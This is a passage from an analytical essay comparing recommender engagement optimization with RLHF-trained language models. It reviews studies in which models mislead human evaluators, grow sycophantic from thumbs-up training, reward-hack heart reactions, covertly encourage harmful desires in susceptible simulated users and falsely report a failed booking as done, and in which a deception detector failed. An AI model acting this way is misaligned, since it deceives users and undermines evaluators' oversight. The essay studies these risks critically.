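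The law also shifted the case's focus away from ranking. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. But recommenders choose content, and strong models differ from weak ones in what they choose. Before the trial, Meta had asked for a separate ruling that the law barred claims of harm from recommended content. Kuhl refused on procedural grounds, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), because such a ruling wouldn't have disposed of a whole claim. She allowed the jury to consider harm from infinite scrolling.

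Meta argues that the trial evidence tied K.G.M.'s difficulties to what she watched, not to features such as autoplay. If so, the verdict is legally weaker, but the recommender seems more involved, since it presumably picked much of what she watched. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that nobody cleanly proved causation in a case involving earlier trauma. Even flawless proof would concern one user's experience of a whole product and wouldn't compare her use under old and new models.

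Settlements are weaker evidence, because a company may pay to avoid a risk even if it expects to win. Meta said in a court filing that penalties in the states' case could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible. In the proposed settlement, Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time, pauses during use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on "like" counts. It also agreed to controls on harmful content, which may affect what the recommender can show teenagers. The time caps and notification rules would apply equally to an app with a chronological feed.

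## From recommenders to AI systems judged by people

Developers train many language models on human judgment, much as companies train recommenders on clicks. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. This training rewards answers that mislead raters into approving them as much as answers that deserve approval.

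The strong argument treats the history of recommenders as a preview of what such training will do as models improve. It needs four premises:

1. Stronger recommender models raised time spent while the objective, content and interface stayed the same.
2. Part of that rise came from exploiting weaknesses of judgment or self-control.
3. That part grows as the optimizer gets stronger.
4. Human evaluators have similar weaknesses, and training can find them.

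### What recommenders can establish

The first premise has the best evidence. YouTube's larger, better-designed ranker raised time on recommended videos by 0.45%, and a version of OneRec with ten times the parameters added 0.64 percentage points of watch time. Effects this small may seem a poor basis for a forecast. One reply is that time is a poor measure of a model's power, because each extra minute has to come out of sleep, work or another app. A recommender could get much better at influencing what people watch while barely changing how long they watch. That may well be right, but if time spent doesn't reflect the extra power, it can't be evidence that the power grew.

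The second premise is probably true of some launches. Self-control problems seem to cause about a third of social media use, but nobody has measured how much of the gain from a better model comes from matching and how much from exploitation. The main objection is that exploits eventually make people less active, as in Facebook's clickbait test, so companies have a reason to remove them. That reason doesn't apply to exploits too mild to drive anyone away.

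The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support from evidence on recommenders. The premise is also ambiguous, because exploitation could grow in absolute terms or as a share of an item's appeal. Suppose an item's appeal is the sum of its real value to a person and its power to exploit them, and that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. Picking the most appealing of 10 items yields, on average, 1.1 standard deviations of each, while picking from 1,000 yields 2.3 of each. The larger search finds stronger exploits, but they make up half the gain both times, and people also get about twice as much real value. If extreme exploits are more common than extremely valuable items, a long search finds mostly exploits and their share rises, whereas if they are less common, their share falls.

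None of the published recommender tests distinguishes these cases. In simulations where planning systems shift users' tastes, exploitation grows as the planning horizon lengthens, but the designers built in the opportunity for it.

The fourth premise is different because researchers can test it directly, without recommenders.

### Steering people in simple games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI opponents to push people toward particular choices. In the first of three games, a player repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each pick, the opponent decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give its target square more rewards than the other.

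Training the opponent on real people would have taken too many rounds, so Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 earlier players and trained the opponent against that network. They then tested the opponent on 157 new people, who picked the target square 70% of the time instead of 50%.

Its main tactic was to put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to look there. Suppose a player has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of picking the target each time. They find about 20 of the 25 rewards on the target but only 5 of the 25 on the other square. Both squares have the same number of rewards, but the player has found four times as many on the target, so they keep picking it.

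In the second game, people had to press a key when a common signal appeared and not press it when a rare one did. Rearranging the rare signals raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. In the third game, people invested money with an opponent that could return part of it. An opponent trained to maximize its own earnings made generous repayments early, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalize earnings, used similar methods to narrow the gap between the players' earnings.

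These results show that an optimizer can find ways to steer people by training against a model of them. RLHF has the same structure, with the reward model standing in for the evaluator. The effect is somewhat weaker on real people, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the network that imitated them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports a larger drop in vision, where image changes designed to fool machines also sway people, but far less.

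The games were very different from judging an essay or a program. The stakes were pennies, and players couldn't ask anyone for help. Even a rational player could have lost the first game, because the opponent controlled the evidence, so losing it is a weak sign of irrationality. But an evaluator who sees only what a model presents is in a similar position. Dezfouli and colleagues also didn't compare weaker and stronger opponents, so their results don't bear on the third premise.

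### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators who had more time and better tools. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could consult the passage and read a model's argument for one of the answers. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

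The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers before and after feedback training, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | What training rewarded | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences between chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
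| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the answers were hardly more correct. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program, but the evaluators' own tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

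In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the training code. The code cut the reading passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it had no way to tell right answers from wrong ones and could reward little except sounding convincing.

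Chandna and colleagues reran the second reading setup with whole passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, that pattern didn't return, though the model learned little. They didn't rerun the other two setups or any of the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which might by itself have favored dense, unreadable programs.

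The original study is still good evidence about evaluators, because people with time, tools and a bonus for accuracy approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this, because the study's model couldn't read the passage, and a competent developer would let it.

The rerun also complicates the third premise, because the model learned to be right when being right could earn approval. Wen and colleagues had found something similar in their own control, where a model trained on true correctness improved at the task and misled evaluators far less often. A more capable model can be right more often, so it may have less need to mislead evaluators. But on tasks too hard for the model, a convincing wrong answer is still the easiest way to win approval. Those tasks are also harder for evaluators to check, and developers give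 better models harder work.

### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. These cases are closer to recommenders, because a user's thumbs-up takes about as much thought as a click.

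In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model became noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Offline evaluations had generally looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because people in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

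OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The episode is strong evidence for the fourth premise, because ordinary approval from real users favored a model that served them worse. But OpenAI changed the objective, so the episode provides little evidence about the third premise. Its quick end is only partly reassuring, because flattery is easy to spot in a transcript and a less visible exploit could have lasted much longer.

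In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and compared them in a live test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of heart reactions |
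|---|---|
| 0 | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 3 more hearts per 10,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and both heart-trained versions scored lower on safety. The models became bubblier, and too much optimization produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

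Giving approval more weight thus won more approval, but also more behavior that nobody wanted. A more capable model with the same weight might behave differently. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model's scores for ten earlier chatbots correlated at 0.95 with the rates of hearts in live tests. Offline scores for recommenders predict live results much less reliably. If the correlation is as strong for other kinds of approval, a developer can search offline for what pleases people and expect it to work in live use.

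An improvement in average user feedback can hide harm to a minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful desires, while it behaved properly with everyone else.

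Invented approval rates show why rarity doesn't protect the 2%:

| Chatbot's behavior | Approval from 98% of users | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Targeting beats honesty by 1.7%, about the same relative gain as OneRec's best published lift in watch time. A company that saw a lift of that size in an A/B test would normally launch the change. A tiny average gain in engagement therefore doesn't rule out serious exploitation of a few people, which weakens the objection to the second premise that the lifts are too small to matter.

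In another simulated setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the chatbot learned to tell the user falsely that the booking had gone through. Mixing safety examples into training improved scores on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behavior much. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

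Williams and colleagues expect more powerful optimizers to manipulate more effectively, but they didn't test this. They used language models to simulate the users, and wrote the susceptible users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Vulnerability may be harder to detect in real users. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

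Evidence from real conversations fits part of the pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over decisions that depended on their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

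The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, while models were improving rapidly, as we would expect from the third premise. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the pool of raters may have changed, or that raters may have come to trust AI more. Their comparison was also observational, so people with certain problems may just give more generous ratings.

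*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that avoids that difficulty by comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of a chatbot. People who discussed a personal conflict with the sycophantic version rated it higher for quality and trust and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict. Satisfaction and the intention to return both rose while the advice arguably got worse, which weakens the case for treating higher satisfaction as a sign of better matching, as is often done with recommenders.

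### Persuasion and model scale

Recommender companies have published almost nothing that plots a human response against model size, but researchers have done this for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's.

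The models' training computation varied by a factor of more than 10,000. The table compares the effect of scaling with the effects of other changes, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the computation, open models with identical later training | +1.83 |
| Ten times the computation, models with their developers' own later training | +0.32, not distinguishable from zero |
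| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.50 |
| Choosing the reply a reward model scored highest, open models | +2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Information about the person | +0.43 |

The second row is the cleanest evidence for the third premise because it holds later training fixed and measures the effect on real people, which is about 0.55 points per doubling. The reward model in the fifth row works much like a recommender, except that it picks from at least 12 candidate replies that the language model writes for each turn. It made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one, so weak models can gain a lot from optimization for the right target.

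However, people can be persuaded without being exploited. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and a reasonable person should change their mind when they learn something relevant. Larger open models were also more accurate. But telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, and selecting replies with a reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a byproduct of making many claims than the cause of its persuasiveness.

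These models are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people. These people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

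The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and a human typing speed. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So in this setting, the AI's advantage came mainly from volume, and an overseer could remove it by limiting the length and speed of replies.

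A large volume of claims can still exploit a weakness, because people seem to have responded to how much evidence they heard without being able to tell which of it was true. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the speaker had lied.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop matters for elections, but it does little to protect a system trained on ratings, because evaluators rate an answer right after reading it, and training can use the rating long before the effect wears off.

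The 2026 experiments compare AI with people, not small models with large ones, so they don't show whether the gain from scale has continued. AI changed attitudes by an average of about 13.9 points in the two debate studies, compared with 11.8 for the most persuasive unmodified model highlighted in the 2025 results. This difference isn't evidence of a trend, because the issues and control groups differed and the 2026 debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive.

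### Which way the differences cut

A recommender chooses from existing items, whereas a language model can compose an answer for one person at one moment. This should make the language model the more dangerous optimizer. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The difference between recommenders and language models is smaller than it looks, because a video service can choose from billions of items whose makers have spent years learning what holds attention. But they make each video for an audience and can't revise it when a particular viewer raises a doubt.

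The small lifts from recommenders are a poor guide to how much harm a better optimizer could do. Even if recommenders gain less from each improvement because people have only 24 hours in a day, we can't infer that ways to exploit human judgment would run out too. Error rates do have a limit, since nobody can wrongly approve more than 100% of wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had already reached 70% in one setup. But the harm from each mistake has no such limit. An extra minute of video takes up a minute of someone's time, while one wrong approval could let a dangerous flaw into software that millions of people use.

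The best reason to expect evaluators to do better than people scrolling a feed is that evaluators are asked for a considered judgment. They can take another hour, run a test or consult a colleague. Developers can also check some of their judgments against known answers, whereas there is no known answer to how a person should spend the evening. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, sensed a problem that the ratings had missed.

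That protection depends on developers using it. Evaluators who have only three minutes or a thumbs-up button judge much like people scrolling a feed, and OpenAI overruled its testers because the ratings were good. Tools can also fail under optimization, as the Python students' tests did. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the feedback-trained model. Even so, careful evaluation is a real difference from recommenders, and it weakens the forecast most where correct answers are easy to check.

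The last difference is that recommenders infer tastes from billions of weak signals, while a language model can read three sentences and work out that someone is lonely or has already made up their mind. In the simulated therapy setting, that was enough for the model to target particular users. With real people, however, personal information increased persuasion by less than half a point on average and never by more than one point. So far, reasoning about the person seems to be a greater risk to an unusually vulnerable minority than to the typical evaluator. Language models also get far fewer direct reactions to learn from than recommenders do, which makes exploits harder to find by trial and error, though an accurate reward model partly makes up for this.

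### Whether the analogy is still needed

The recommender analogy is now mostly unnecessary for the fourth premise. GPT-4o's sycophancy and Meta's heart reactions show that training on approval can reward behavior that serves people worse. This evidence doesn't depend on how Instagram affected its users.

Persuasion research gives better evidence for the third premise than recommender research does, because it relates a model's size to its effect on people. But the models it covers were instructed to persuade, and it doesn't separate good arguments from exploits. The corrected reading experiment points the other way, since a more capable model with the full passage learned to give better answers. So the direct evidence doesn't strengthen the analogy at its weakest point.

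Recommenders still provide evidence about deployment, because companies have run them on billions of people for years, while most of the experiments on language models lasted minutes, used simulated users or looked at one release. That experience makes it more plausible that a harmful change will look good in a short test, as happened at both Facebook and OpenAI.

To test the third premise directly, researchers would train small, medium and large models on feedback from the same kind of evaluators, with the same reward and enough information to answer correctly. For each size, they would measure how many answers were wrong and how many of those wrong answers evaluators approved. In an invented example, the small model gets 40% of answers wrong and evaluators approve half of those errors, while the large model gets 10% wrong and evaluators approve 90% of them. Approved errors would fall from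 20% of all answers to 9%, but the remaining errors would be much harder to catch. The large model would be safer for routine work, but an evaluator's approval would be much weaker evidence that any particular doubtful answer was right.
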